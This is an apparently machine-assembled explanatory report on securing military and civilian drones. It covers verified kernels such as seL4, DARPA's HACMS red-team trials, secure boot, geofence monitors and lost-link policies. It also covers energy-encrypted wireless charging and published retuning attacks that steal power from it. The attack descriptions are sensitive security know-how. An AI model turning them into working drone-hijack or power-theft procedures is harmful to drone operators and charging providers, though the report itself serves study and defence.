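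A developer's post on the ArduPilot forum, *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, reports that relay software can strip the signature from a command. The developer appended a 4,627-byte signature to a command and sent it through MAVProxy, a program that relays MAVLink messages. MAVProxy received 4,668 bytes and forwarded only the 41-byte command, with no error or warning. A drone that accepted unsigned commands would have had no way to tell that the signature was missing. The developer proposes splitting the signature into ordinary MAVLink messages that relays will forward. Each message holds at most 255 bytes of content, so the signature needs at least 19 messages. If each has a 1% chance of being lost, the complete signature arrives only about 83% of the time without retransmission.

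For most drones, signing every command this way would be wasteful. The two ends can instead use the large post-quantum messages once, before take-off, to agree on a shared key and check each other's identity. They can then protect each command in flight with a short tag computed with that key. Software updates can carry the large signatures because they usually arrive over a fast connection on the ground. The drones most at risk are those whose update check is stored in memory that can't be rewritten, because a drone sold in 2027 with only the old signature check may still be flying in 2035.

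## Proofs and attack trials of onboard software

An attacker who breaks into a drone's onboard computer can take control of the drone even if it rejects every forged command. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has demonstrated this with an ordinary quadcopter. *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that hired attackers broke in through a flaw in the video camera's software, overwrote the keys that protected the control link and flew the drone to their own base. They did not have to break the encryption, because the drone accepted commands sent with the new keys.

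Isolation is the main way to limit this kind of damage. The designer puts each program in its own compartment and lets it exchange only certain messages with the others. Suppose a drone runs ten programs, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that the enemy can exploit. If any one of these flaws lets the enemy take over the whole computer, his chance of doing so is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If the compartments hold and only two of the programs can command the motors, his chance of commanding them falls to about 10%.

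A flaw in the kernel, the part of the operating system that runs with full privileges, can let an attacker into all the compartments at once. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and its developers regularly fix such flaws.

### The seL4 kernel and its proof

seL4 is a much smaller kernel, about 10,000 lines of C, which researchers in Australia wrote and then proved correct. A program on seL4 can use only the objects for which it holds a "capability". This combines a reference to something, such as a block of memory or a message channel, with the right to use it in a particular way. A camera program might hold the right to send messages to the route planner but no right to touch the planner's memory. It then cannot alter that memory, even if the enemy controls the camera program completely.

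The central proof, of functional correctness, shows that the kernel never does anything its written specification forbids. If $B(x)$ is the set of all possible behaviours of $x$, the researchers proved that

$$ B(\text{machine code}) \subseteq B(\text{C code}) \subseteq B(\text{specification}). $$

Compilers have bugs, but Heiser (2026) explains that a separate tool proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. A safety rule that every behaviour in the specification obeys therefore also holds for the machine code on the chip.

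The researchers then proved that the kernel enforces the designer's access policy. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, no program can gain more rights than the policy predicts, alter data the policy doesn't let it alter, or read another program's data without permission.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the seL4 kernel took two person-years to design and write and 11 more to prove correct, plus nine for the tools. The proof runs to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code. At that rate nobody is likely to prove all the software on a drone, so it makes sense to prove the kernel and let it contain the rest. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since seL4 took 227 processor cycles in a standard test of message passing, compared with 206 for a similar unproved kernel.

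Which of seL4's proofs apply to a given drone depends on its chip and settings. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that not all the properties are available on every platform and configuration. The share of Arm platforms with a verified version rose from 13% to 90% within a year, according to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025). But Heiser expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips only by mid-2026. Many drone computers also have several cores, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, a page by the group that created seL4, lists the multi-core version as work in progress.

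The proofs also assume that the hardware works as described. If radiation or a deliberate disturbance of the power supply flips one bit in memory, the kernel may grant a request it should refuse. Cameras and radios can often write to memory without going through the processor, so a hacked camera could bypass the kernel unless separate hardware restricts those writes.

Compartments can also leak information through timing. Two compartments on one processor usually share its cache, a small, fast memory, so a spy program in one can measure how long its own memory accesses take and infer what the other has been doing. A leak of only 100 bits a second would reveal a 256-bit key in under three seconds. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels. In September, Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026) described progress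 on a proof of protection against them, which was still unfinished. This gap matters on a drone that runs its encryption and camera software on the same processor, particularly if the camera software can send the key out over WiFi.

Fisher and colleagues describe a researcher who found 325 bugs by feeding random programs to many compilers, including CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the compiler's description of the hardware. About six processor-years of testing found no case in which the proved part generated wrong code. This is strong evidence that the guarantees of such proofs hold in practice, and that the remaining errors are mostly in the proofs' assumptions, including the specification itself.

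### Rebuilding a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, tested whether this approach could protect real vehicles. A group of companies and universities rebuilt the software, and a red team led by Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, attacked it. The red team had the design documents and all the source code. Physical attacks were out of scope, and everyone assumed the hardware was correct.

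The red team first spent six weeks on the unmodified vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the drone. The second aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a roughly two-tonne helicopter that can carry a pilot or fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, say that the red team compromised the helicopter's original software within an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving outside suppliers' components. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere they liked.

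The developers gave the quadcopter a new processor and operating system and rewrote many of its functions in Ivory, a language they designed to rule out memory errors such as buffer overflows. They proved that the new software, about 80,000 lines of code, would discard any message that was malformed or lacked authentication. The red team then had six weeks to disrupt the drone by radio and failed to break in.

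For the next trial, the developers added a second computer running seL4 to handle the mission and the ground link. One of its compartments held ordinary Linux and camera software, since a real aircraft usually contains some unverified code. The red team again had six weeks, and now also had full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if it had already hacked the camera. It destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight, and it did no better against the helicopter.

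Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, which suggests the method doesn't require a team of mathematicians. They first moved the whole mission program, 87,000 lines of C++, into a single compartment on seL4. This added no security, because an intruder in the program could still reach everything the program controlled. They then split it into several compartments with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the communication, encryption and mission management in Ivory and left the camera software on Linux.

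The flight computer, which keeps the helicopter in the air, ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. Cofer and colleagues thought this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew a course near Mesa, Arizona, during two cyberattacks. One used a virus on a USB device plugged in during maintenance. In the other, malicious camera software tried to divert the helicopter into airspace marked as forbidden for the test. The attacks damaged some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

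### What the red team still found

Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. The red team's report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the developers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but says that vulnerabilities remained.

One air vehicle violated its geofence, the boundary of the area where it may fly, because the specification did not match what the designers wanted. The red team found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the software relied on a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Communication flaws remained because the programme had excluded much of that subject from its scope early on. Some users had also misunderstood what the tools guaranteed.

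The two accounts can both be right if a vulnerability means a departure from the specification, which is what the proofs rule out. But a drone that leaves its permitted area is still a problem for its owner, even if its software meets the specification. Draper Laboratory's account deserves more weight here because Cofer and colleagues were describing their own work, although Draper's account gives few details and refers readers to separate assessment reports.

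The failed break-ins alone are weaker evidence than they look. A team with a 75% chance of success in any six-week trial would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. The result is convincing mainly because the proofs explain why the usual methods failed. In August 2021, DARPA also invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to attack the quadcopter, and none succeeded. This adds little evidence, since a few days of attacks at a convention are a much easier test than six weeks of attacks by professionals with the source code.

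The method may not transfer to every aircraft. It works when a layout of compartments can enforce the required property, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that it helps less when safety depends on many large programs all behaving correctly. No complete proof covered the whole aircraft, so only an informal argument linked the kernel's guarantees to the aircraft's security.

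A stronger enemy could do things that the rules excluded, such as tampering with a chip or capturing a drone and extracting its keys. Such an enemy could also steal an operator's identity. Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward remedy for this, because their drones had to treat any command from an authorised user as legitimate. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) makes the related objection that discarding malformed messages doesn't stop an attacker who can send well-formed ones.

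### Successor programmes and use by 2026

DARPA followed HACMS with Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, which aimed to make the approach "repeatable, scalable, more incremental" (Cofer, 2022). A later programme, PROVERS, aims to make the proofs usable by ordinary software developers and has its own red team.

Collins Aerospace (2025), which leads one of the PROVERS teams, reports running its RapidEdge mission software on seL4 in a simulated surveillance mission with several drones and real hardware. The software ran unmodified in a single compartment, much like Boeing's first step, which was necessary but didn't make the helicopter safer. The compartment does not protect one part of RapidEdge from another, but if it controls every input and output, as Collins Aerospace says, it can still protect other systems from RapidEdge. According to seL4 Summit (2026), the team is now applying its design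 tools to this and other autonomous systems.

The project on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, may be the most informative. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) names it as the first of several pilot projects on operational equipment, each lasting about 24 months, so results are likely around mid-2027. The Air Force chose the Reaper partly because its technical and cultural barriers were low, so success there would be weaker evidence that the approach works on more difficult aircraft. Supply Chain Connect's *DARPA Rolls Out New Software Systems Accelerator Program* quotes Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, describing a plan to fund a red-team assessment before and after each retrofit, which would measure the improvement much better than testing only the finished product.

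In the slides *Provable Security*, Shull (2026), the Pentagon official responsible for software, claims more than 20 successful transitions of DARPA's methods to military acquisition programmes. The slides don't name the systems, and a transition to an acquisition programme doesn't mean that a drone in service uses the methods. Shull lists a shortage of experts and a lack of clear policy among the obstacles, and calls the belief that the methods cost too much a misconception. Dismissing that belief seems premature, because Shull's office is still working out how to compare the methods' cost-effectiveness with that of other security measures.

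His slides also propose five levels of assurance, so that a programme can start cheaply. It would first extract an accurate description of the system's architecture and list the valid inputs at every interface. It would then certify that the code is free of memory errors, and only after that attempt proofs. This order is sensible because the first two steps would already show a programme office which parts of an old drone a hacked camera can reach.

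seL4's clearest military use today is in communications. UNSW, the Sydney university where much of the research took place, says several defence forces have deployed AltaCrypt, a secure communication device built on seL4. In *OS Perspective of MCS Safety*, Heiser (2026) lists satellites, cars and autonomous vehicles among seL4's real-world uses, but does not say how many there are or which parts seL4 protects.

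### Checking which software is running

A proof about one version of a program does not protect a drone that runs another, a problem that secure boot addresses. When the drone starts, the processor first runs a small program that the manufacturer stored in read-only memory. This program checks the next program's signature and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks the next in the same way until the whole system is running. The first program and the public key it uses to check signatures form the root of trust.

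An attacker may still be able to install an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. To prevent this, the drone stores a minimum version number in a counter that can only go up, and rejects anything older. Good update systems also keep two copies of the software, so that a failed update leaves a working one. The owner should raise the minimum only after the new version has been shown to work. Otherwise, if the new version fails, the counter may block the old one and leave the drone with no working software.

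Attestation lets the owner check the drone from outside. As each program loads, a protected chip adds its fingerprint to a running record:

$$ r_i = H\big(r_{i-1} \,\|\, H(\text{program}_i)\big), $$

where $H$ is a hash function. The owner sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the final record. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying yesterday's answer. If the record doesn't match the expected value, the ground station can refuse to load a mission.

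Secure boot and attestation do not detect an intruder who exploits a buffer overflow after the drone has started. The files are still genuine and the attestation record is still correct, even though the attacker now controls the program in memory. The two measures also do not help if the attacker has broken into the factory and signed his own update. Isolation is therefore still needed alongside them.

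### A simple controller and a forbidden route

A drone's route planner may be too complicated to verify, especially if it uses machine learning. Engineers can instead add a small monitor and a simple backup controller. The planner normally flies the drone, but if the monitor detects that the drone is about to break a safety rule, it hands control to the backup, which might only be able to brake and hover. Engineers then need to prove correct only the monitor, the backup and the switch between planner and backup. The geofence in HACMS worked on this principle, overriding any other software that would have flown the drone out of the permitted area.

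The monitor has to act early enough. If the drone flies at speed $v$, the system takes time $t$ to react and the drone can slow down at a rate $a$, it needs a distance of

$$ d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} $$

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, that is 60 metres.

Suppose the railway drone is allowed to fly up to 200 metres from the track, and an attacker has planted malicious code in its camera computer to make the drone fly over an airfield 350 metres north of the line. The code first tries to overwrite the route in the mission software's memory, but the kernel blocks this because the camera holds no capability for that memory. The code then tries to send an order straight to the flight computer, but no channel connects the camera computer to it.

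The camera can still send messages to the mission software, because it has to report obstacles. It reports a false obstacle and asks for a detour through a point over the airfield. The mission software compares the point with the permitted area and rejects it. It also has to check the line between points, because on a bend in the railway two permitted points can have forbidden ground between them. If the specification omitted this check, even a perfect proof would not reveal the mistake. If the drone heads north anyway, the monitor, which is the last safeguard, makes it brake 140 metres from the track.

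A strong tailwind might halve the braking to 2 metres per second squared. The drone would then need 110 metres to stop and end up 50 metres outside the permitted area. This is the same kind of mistake that let the HACMS red team crash the ground vehicle. A spoofer could also give the monitor a false position, making it enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

The attacker can still request a permitted detour, say 100 metres north, and make the drone film the wrong thing. Isolation and a geofence prevent the worst outcome, but they can't ensure that a hacked camera's output is accurate.

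### When the link fails or the machine detects tampering

HACMS required the aircraft to carry out a preset behaviour if it lost contact with the ground, but someone still had to choose that behaviour. An adversary can exploit every option, usually with a cheap jammer.

Returning home is a good default for a surveillance drone that loses its link, but it lets an enemy end the mission by jamming the link, at no risk to himself. He can also follow the drone to its operator, so it is safer for the drone to stop short of the launch site. Since he may be spoofing GPS as well, it is also safer for the drone to retrace its outward path using its camera and inertial sensors.

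Landing immediately protects people on the ground if the drone has a fault, and it suits a drone flying over its owner's territory, but over hostile territory it lets anyone with a jammer capture the drone.

If a drone continues its mission after losing contact, an enemy can block a recall by jamming. The enemy might do this when civilians arrive at the target, because he would welcome the scandal of an attack on them. An armed drone should therefore have a time limit, and probably a rule that it may not attack after a certain period without contact.

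Disabling a drone when it detects tampering, by erasing its keys or destroying it, makes sense if capture is the main worry. But an attacker who can imitate tampering can then disable the fleet. For example, if a drone disables itself after ten messages with invalid tags, anyone with a transmitter can disable it by sending ten such messages. False alarms also disable drones. If a tamper sensor goes off by mistake once in 10,000 flights, a fleet of 1,000 drones that fly 100 times each will lose about ten.

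A drone's response to signs of a takeover should depend on how hard those signs are to fake. Bad messages and a lost link are easy to cause from a distance and should never trigger anything irreversible. A broken seal inside the case is much better evidence, because breaking it requires physical access to the drone. A drone that fails attestation before take-off can stay on the ground. If it fails in the air, it should first hand control to the backup controller and make its weapons safe, since destroying it over a town could hurt people below.

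The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons restricts these behaviours but does not prescribe any of them. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform has lost or degraded communications, it must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. It may apparently still attack the targets the operator did select, so the rule does not solve the problem of civilians who arrive later. The directive also requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the potential consequences of a failure or of interference by unauthorised parties. It does not require a mathematical proof or any particular kernel.

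A designer could enforce the rule on lost communications with the same kind of isolation that protects a geofence. A small trusted program would store the operator's list of targets and control the weapon's release, so that neither a hacked camera nor a faulty planner could add a target. The program would still depend on other software, which an attacker could deceive, to identify the target in view. The Pentagon's 2026 review of the directive may change these requirements.

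## Encrypted wireless power: principle and experiments

An owner who can't be certain of keeping intruders out of a drone's software might still hope to control its energy supply. Wireless power transfer delivers electrical energy by magnetic field, radio waves or light. For more than a decade, engineers have worked on energy encryption, in which the transmitter varies the power signal according to a secret key so that only authorised receivers can draw much energy from it. In laboratory tests, this works well against unauthorised receivers that do not adapt, but poorly against those that do.

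### How resonance selects a receiver

Most wireless chargers use two coils. An alternating current in the transmitter's coil produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the receiver's coil. The receiver's coil also opposes changes in its own current, and this opposition grows with frequency. Engineers therefore add a capacitor, whose effect is opposite and shrinks as the frequency rises. The two cancel at the resonant frequency

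$$ f = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}, $$

where $L$ is the coil's inductance and $C$ is the capacitance. At this frequency only the resistance $R$ of the load limits the current. At any other frequency, some opposition is left over:

$$ X = 2\pi f L - \frac{1}{2\pi f C}. $$

For the same induced voltage, the receiver then draws only a fraction $R^2/(R^2+X^2)$ of its full power.

Take a receiver with an 80 μH coil and a 25 Ω load. It needs a capacitor of about 127 nF to resonate at 50 kHz, and one of about 22 nF to resonate at 120 kHz. Suppose the transmitter moves from 50 to 120 kHz and the receiver keeps its 127 nF capacitor. The coil now contributes 60.3 Ω and the capacitor cancels only 10.5 Ω of it, so the receiver draws

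$$ \frac{25^2}{25^2 + 49.8^2} \approx 20\% $$

of full power. That is a big reduction, but a thief might be quite happy with a fifth of the energy. With a 5 Ω load the same receiver would draw only 1%, because a lower resistance makes the resonance sharper.

The sharpness of the resonance also determines how far the transmitter has to shift its frequency. In this example, a receiver with the 25 Ω load draws about half its full power when the frequency is 25 kHz away from its resonance. With the 5 Ω load, the power falls by half at about 5 kHz. A designer who wants many usable frequencies in a limited band therefore needs sharp resonances.

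### A secret sequence of frequencies

*Energy Encryption for Wireless Power Transfer* (Zhang, Chau and colleagues, 2015) uses this property for security. The power source changes its frequency in a chaotic sequence, which looks random but follows a simple rule. It gives the authorised receiver a security key, which lets the receiver adjust its circuit in step. A receiver without the key is tuned to the wrong frequency most of the time. Simulations and an experiment supported the idea. Because the key has to reach the receiver, the scheme still depends on a data link with ordinary cryptography.

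A forerunner from the same group shows the mechanism in detail. In Zhang, Chau and colleagues (2014), *An efficient wireless power transfer system with security considerations*, the sequence comes from the logistic map,

$$ \xi_{i+1} = 3.9\,\xi_i\,(1-\xi_i), $$

which keeps producing irregular numbers between 0 and 1. The transmitter multiplies its best frequency by $\delta_i = 0.95 + 0.1\,\xi_i$, so the frequency stays within 5% of that value. The authorised receiver computes the same $\delta_i$ and divides its capacitance by $\delta_i^2$, which keeps it in resonance. In simulation, the authorised receiver got about 7 volts and the unauthorised one about 0.3 volts. Their efficiencies were about 94% and less than 5%.

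This result is hard to explain from the published component values. That coil, capacitor and load give a broad resonance, so by the formula above, a receiver tuned to the bottom of the 10% frequency range would still draw about 90% of full power when the transmitter was at the top. The simulated unauthorised receiver must have been mistuned by far more than the secret sequence alone would cause. The principle is sound, but it needs a sharper resonance or a much wider frequency range.

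Later versions from the University of Hong Kong used wider ranges and other chaotic rules. *Energy-Security-Based Contactless Battery Charging System for Roadway-Powered Electric Vehicles* (Zhang, Chau and colleagues) applied the idea to roads that charge cars as they drive. *Continuously Variable-Frequency Energy-Encrypted Wireless Power Transfer* (Liu, Chau and colleagues, 2019) also varied how long the transmitter stayed on each frequency. In a bench test, the authorised receiver collected 101 watts, while two unauthorised ones collected 1.78 and 0.45 watts. *Energy-Encrypted Wireless Power Transfer for Electric Vehicle Dynamic Charging* (Liu, Chau and colleagues, 2019) simulated a version for moving cars, which delivered 499 watts to the authorised car and less than 3 watts to each of the others.

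The bench figures are impressive, but the unauthorised receivers were easy to exclude. Their basic resonances were designed to be near 30 and 9 kHz, while the authorised receiver's was near 20 kHz, and apparently nobody tried to retune them. The test therefore shows that the scheme keeps out a neighbour's charger that happens to be nearby, which is useful, but it provides little evidence that the scheme would stop a thief.

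Chaotic sequences are also a weak way to keep the frequencies secret. Suppose the best frequency in the 2014 scheme is 100 kHz and a thief measures 98 kHz. He can work out that $\xi$ is 0.3, so the next value is $3.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.819$ and the next frequency will be 103.2 kHz. If the constant 3.9 were secret, he could calculate it from two successive measurements. The rule with varying durations is only slightly better, because a thief who knows the constants can predict the third frequency from the previous two. A designer could easily fix this by generating the sequence with a standard cipher, but the thief does not need to predict the frequencies to steal power.

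### The energy is still there

Energy encryption is not encryption in the strict sense, in which a copied message is useless without the key. Any coil tuned to the field's current frequency can collect its energy. That frequency is the only secret, and anyone can find it by measuring the field.

*Safe and Secure Wireless Power Transfer Networks* (Liu, Yıldırım and colleagues, 2016) had already objected that wirelessly transmitted energy "can be neither encrypted nor authenticated". The paper is about power sent by radio waves, which travel further than the field of a charging coil, but in both cases energy from the owner's transmitter is physically no different from energy from anyone else's.

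Their position is less absolute than that sentence suggests. To deal with "freeriders", receivers that collect energy somebody else has requested, they propose that the transmitter change its frequency and power as it runs and tell only the receivers that made a request. Zhang and Chau had already built roughly this system. The claim about encryption is right by definition, and the proposed remedy relies on the fact that a secret frequency can still make theft less efficient, to a degree that depends on the thief's equipment.

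The scheme resembles frequency hopping on a control link, but slowness hurts an energy thief less than it hurts a jammer. A thief who misses the beginning of each hop collects only a little less energy.

### Sensing the field and retuning

Hui Wang, Stefan Goetz and their colleagues have attacked these schemes three times. In each attack, the thief's receiver senses the field, determines its frequency and adjusts its capacitance until it resonates.

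The adjustable part of the receiver uses two capacitors and an electronic switch instead of a large bank of capacitors. One capacitor is always connected, and the switch connects the other for part of each cycle. The longer the second capacitor stays connected, the larger the average capacitance. Varying this time lets the receiver tune continuously across a wide band.

The first attack, in 2024, used a small extra coil to sense the field and took 78 to 84% of the energy that an authorised receiver would have collected. It needed about 100 milliseconds to follow a new frequency, so a transmitter that changed frequency more than ten times a second could have outpaced it.

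Wang, Tashakor and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Energy-Theft Attack on Frequency-Varying Wireless Power without Additional Sensors*, removed both the extra coil and most of the delay. Their receiver starts with the second capacitor disconnected. This keeps the circuit fixed, so its current follows the field in a clean wave even though the circuit is out of tune. The controller finds the frequency by timing the wave's zero crossings, then looks up the right switching time in a table it prepared earlier. In the experiment, the transmitter jumped between 65 and 125 kHz, and the attacker caught up within 120 to 200 microseconds.

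At 65 kHz, the attacker drew 37.8 watts, or 90% of the 42 watts drawn by a receiver tuned exactly to that frequency. At 125 kHz, the attacker drew about two-thirds of the authorised power, so the paper's headline figure of 65% is close to the attacker's worst case. The fixed receiver tuned to 65 kHz drew far less at 125 kHz, about 7%.

The third attack mainly improved the speed. Wang, Schotten and Goetz (2025), in *Ultra-Fast Wireless Power Hacking*, went back to using a sensor coil but made better use of it. If $M$ is the coupling between the transmitter's coil and the thief's, and $I_T$ is the transmitter's current, the thief's current is

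$$ I_H = \frac{j\,2\pi f M\, I_T}{R + jX}, $$

where $j$ marks a quarter-cycle shift in timing. At resonance $X$ is zero, and the current rises and falls exactly in step with the voltage in the sensor coil. If the current runs ahead, the circuit has too little capacitance, and if it lags, the circuit has too much. The controller therefore always knows which way to correct, and it doesn't need to know the values of its own components. The earlier design had to try different settings and see which gave the most current, which took much longer.

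This receiver followed the transmitter from 75 to 220 kHz. At the two frequencies where the experiment also included a correctly tuned receiver, it drew at least 76% as much power as the tuned one. When the transmitter jumped from 220 to 75 kHz, it lagged the tuned receiver by only about 2.5 cycles, or 33 microseconds. It did this with known component values; in simulation without them, it took about four to seven cycles to adjust. Needing these values is a small limitation, because a thief who has built his own receiver can measure its components.

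### What the bench results can support

All of these experiments were done on a laboratory table. In both 2025 experiments the gap between the coils was 20 mm, whereas Liu and colleagues give 100 to 200 mm as the usual distance for a car. The voltages in the last study imply that the thief's load received between 2 and 12 watts. That load was a plain resistor, so the 76% does not include the losses of converting the current to charge a battery. Wang and colleagues found in simulation that the attack became slightly less efficient when they increased the gap from 20 to 60 mm, because the receiver collected less energy while the switch wasted about as much as before.

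None of these limits seems likely to make the scheme secure. A larger gap also reduces the power the authorised receiver gets, and the thief can build a bigger coil. He doesn't pay for the energy, so he has little reason to care whether he gets 76% or 50%.

A thief also has plenty of time to carry out the attack. Wang and colleagues say that a car at 200 km/h takes 360 microseconds to pass over a 20 cm coil, but the correct figure is 3.6 milliseconds, ten times as long. They also point out that Bluetooth and WiFi usually take several milliseconds to deliver a message, so a thief could find the new frequency before an authorised receiver heard about it. That comparison is less convincing, because an authorised receiver that already holds the key can calculate the whole sequence in advance and needs only an accurate clock.

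Faster hopping reduces the energy a thief can take. If he loses 3 cycles at each hop, he misses about 3% of the energy when the transmitter stays on each frequency for 100 cycles, and 30% when it stays for 10. But very fast hopping also requires the authorised receiver to have a resonance that is both sharp and quick to respond, and making it quicker makes it less sharp. The current in a resonant circuit builds up gradually, with a time constant of $2L/R$. For the 80 μH coil with the 5 Ω load, this is 32 microseconds, or nearly four cycles at 120 kHz. The 25 Ω load cuts it to less than one cycle, but with that load the resonance was so broad that a mistuned copy still drew 20%.

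The transmitter might instead detect the theft. If it sends 100 watts, normally loses 10, and authorised receivers report getting 60, then 30 watts have gone somewhere else. According to Wang and colleagues, some systems make this comparison and switch frequency when the missing share looks too large. Switching stops a receiver with fixed tuning, but a thief who can retune will follow the transmitter to the next frequency. The transmitter can shut down, but then the authorised receivers lose power too.

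Small thefts may also be hard to notice. Liu and colleagues put a radio-frequency power transmitter and four receivers in an area 2.5 metres square and had a person stand in different places. The person's presence alone changed the received energy considerably. A drone moving over a charging pad would probably cause variations at least as large, so a thief who took only a little energy could go undetected.

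Both 2025 attacks have since appeared in journals, as *Fast Unauthorized Energy Decryption* (2026) and *Ultra-Fast Wireless Energy Hacking for Roadway Charging* (Wang, Schotten and Goetz, 2026). No published scheme appears to counter them, and no other group seems to have replicated them. The idea is simple enough that independent confirmation would be unsurprising, although the exact percentages may differ on other equipment.

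The most obvious way to strengthen the scheme is to transmit on several frequencies at once. Wang and his colleagues want to attack such a system next, and suggest that the thief could find the strongest frequency and take energy from that. They also note that their receiver cannot yet handle distortion or jamming. A transmitter could perhaps add weak decoy signals to confuse the thief's sensor, but it would have to do so without wasting much power or disturbing other equipment, and nobody has shown how well this would work.

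The October 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues concludes that simple frequency changes offer limited protection, and the September paper says this holds "no matter which cipher or sequence" the transmitter uses. Both suggest physical measures, such as separate lanes for paying drivers and roadside cameras. The equivalent for a military charging pad is a fence and a guard. The fenced area can be small because a magnetic charging field fades within a short distance of the coil.

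### Authenticating the charger

A different design protects the receiver from a hostile charger. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a chip that blocks charging until it has authenticated the charger. MIT News' *Secure wireless chargers* presents it as a defence against counterfeit chargers, whose power surges could destroy a device's circuits. The chip detunes its own receiver rather than unauthorised ones, although articles on energy security sometimes group it with energy encryption.

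The receiver's chip first sends the charger a challenge that only the holder of a valid private key can answer. According to the MIT Technology Licensing Office's *Cryptography System for Wireless Charging Modules*, the receiver stores several public keys and the charger stores one private key. The receiver accepts power if one of its public keys matches the charger's private key. Because the receiver stores only public keys, capturing it does not help an enemy imitate a charger.

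The receiver has a large main coil and a small auxiliary coil, each with one capacitor. A variable resistance controls the current in the auxiliary coil. When the resistance is low, that coil produces a strong magnetic field, which shifts the main coil's resonance far enough to prevent charging. A higher resistance shifts it less and only slows the charging. This arrangement avoids the switches of an ordinary tuning circuit, which must withstand large voltages or currents and are hard to fit on a chip.

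Partial detuning can also help devices share a charger. When two devices charge together, the nearer one can take nearly all the power. MIT's *A Wireless Power Receiver With Active Detuning For Charger Authentication* describes how a receiver can detune itself to leave more power for one further away. This would help several small drones share one pad if they all cooperate.

For a drone, the chip would make it harder to plant a false charging pad that damages the battery. It would not stop anyone from stealing the owner's power, because a thief would build a receiver without the chip. Requiring the drone to prove its identity before the charger switches on would instead protect an empty pad quite well. Once the field is on, a second receiver within reach can also draw power from it, so authentication works best when there is room for only one receiver.

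### Beams that reach a drone in flight

Coils can charge a parked drone but are little use for one flying at 500 metres. Power beaming sends energy over a distance in a directed beam, usually laser or microwave. An undirected radio transmitter would not supply enough power. Liu and colleagues cite a public exposure limit of 457.5 microwatts per square centimetre at 915 MHz. At that intensity, a drone with a tenth of a square metre of antenna could collect less than half a watt, while a small drone typically needs 100 watts or more to hover.

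In May 2025 DARPA reported a record for laser power beaming, in which a receiver 8.6 km from the laser delivered more than 800 watts during a 30-second transmission. Both were on the ground, so the beam had to pass through the dense air near the surface, which makes such a distance harder to achieve. At 800 watts, 30 seconds gives 24 kilojoules, enough to keep a drone that uses 150 watts in the air for less than three minutes. The trial showed that useful power can cross a long distance, but it did not test whether a laser can stay on a small receiver that is moving and vibrating.

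The companies developing a laser charging system for the K1000ULE, a long-endurance electric surveillance drone, say that they charged one by laser in April 2026. They have a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible given the DARPA result. Judging how close the system is to regular use would require independent figures for power, duration and weather.

A beam protects energy by its shape. Its width at distance $r$ is at best about

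$$ w \approx \frac{2.44\,\lambda\, r}{D}, $$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $D$ the width of the transmitting lens or dish. With a 20 cm lens and a wavelength of one micrometre, a laser spot at 8.6 km is about 10 cm wide, although turbulent air makes it larger. A microwave beam at 5.8 GHz from a dish of the same size would be more than 5 km wide. Microwave transmitters therefore need enormous antennas to get the same privacy over this distance.

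A thief who wants energy from a narrow laser beam has to put a receiver inside it. An ordinary solar cell suited to the wavelength will do, without a key or any particular tuning. But whatever he collects no longer reaches the drone, so the drone can report the loss and the transmitter can switch off. When a coil relies on a secret frequency, anyone nearby can try to retune a receiver to it, and several receivers can draw power at once. Wang and colleagues mention a similar approach for coils, which shapes the magnetic field so that it reaches only the authorised user. The transmitter must know exactly where that user is, which is difficult on a road. A laser transmitter has to locate the drone anyway in order to hit it.

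However, a narrow beam can still reach the wrong drone, so the drone has to identify itself over an authenticated link. An enemy who imitates its tracking signal might draw the beam to his own machine. Cloud can also block the beam, as can smoke, which takes no technical skill to produce. A responsible operator will make the laser switch off whenever something enters its path, so that it doesn't blind a pilot or burn a bird, but an enemy could trigger this shutoff repeatedly by flying a cheap drone through the beam.

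The same kind of trick works against radio-frequency charging. Liu and colleagues describe a malicious receiver that falsely reports radiation above the safety limit, so the transmitter must reduce its power or stop. They also describe attackers who jam charging requests so that they don't reach the transmitter, and attackers who record a genuine request and replay it to a second transmitter. Authentication with counters protects against the replay, but not against jamming or a false report from a receiver that holds a valid key.

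### Would a stolen machine become useless?

A further step, building machines that can run only on keyed power (wireless power that requires a current key), has some merit but would achieve less than it seems to. The idea is that if an enemy stole such a machine, the owner would withdraw the key and the machine would soon stop.

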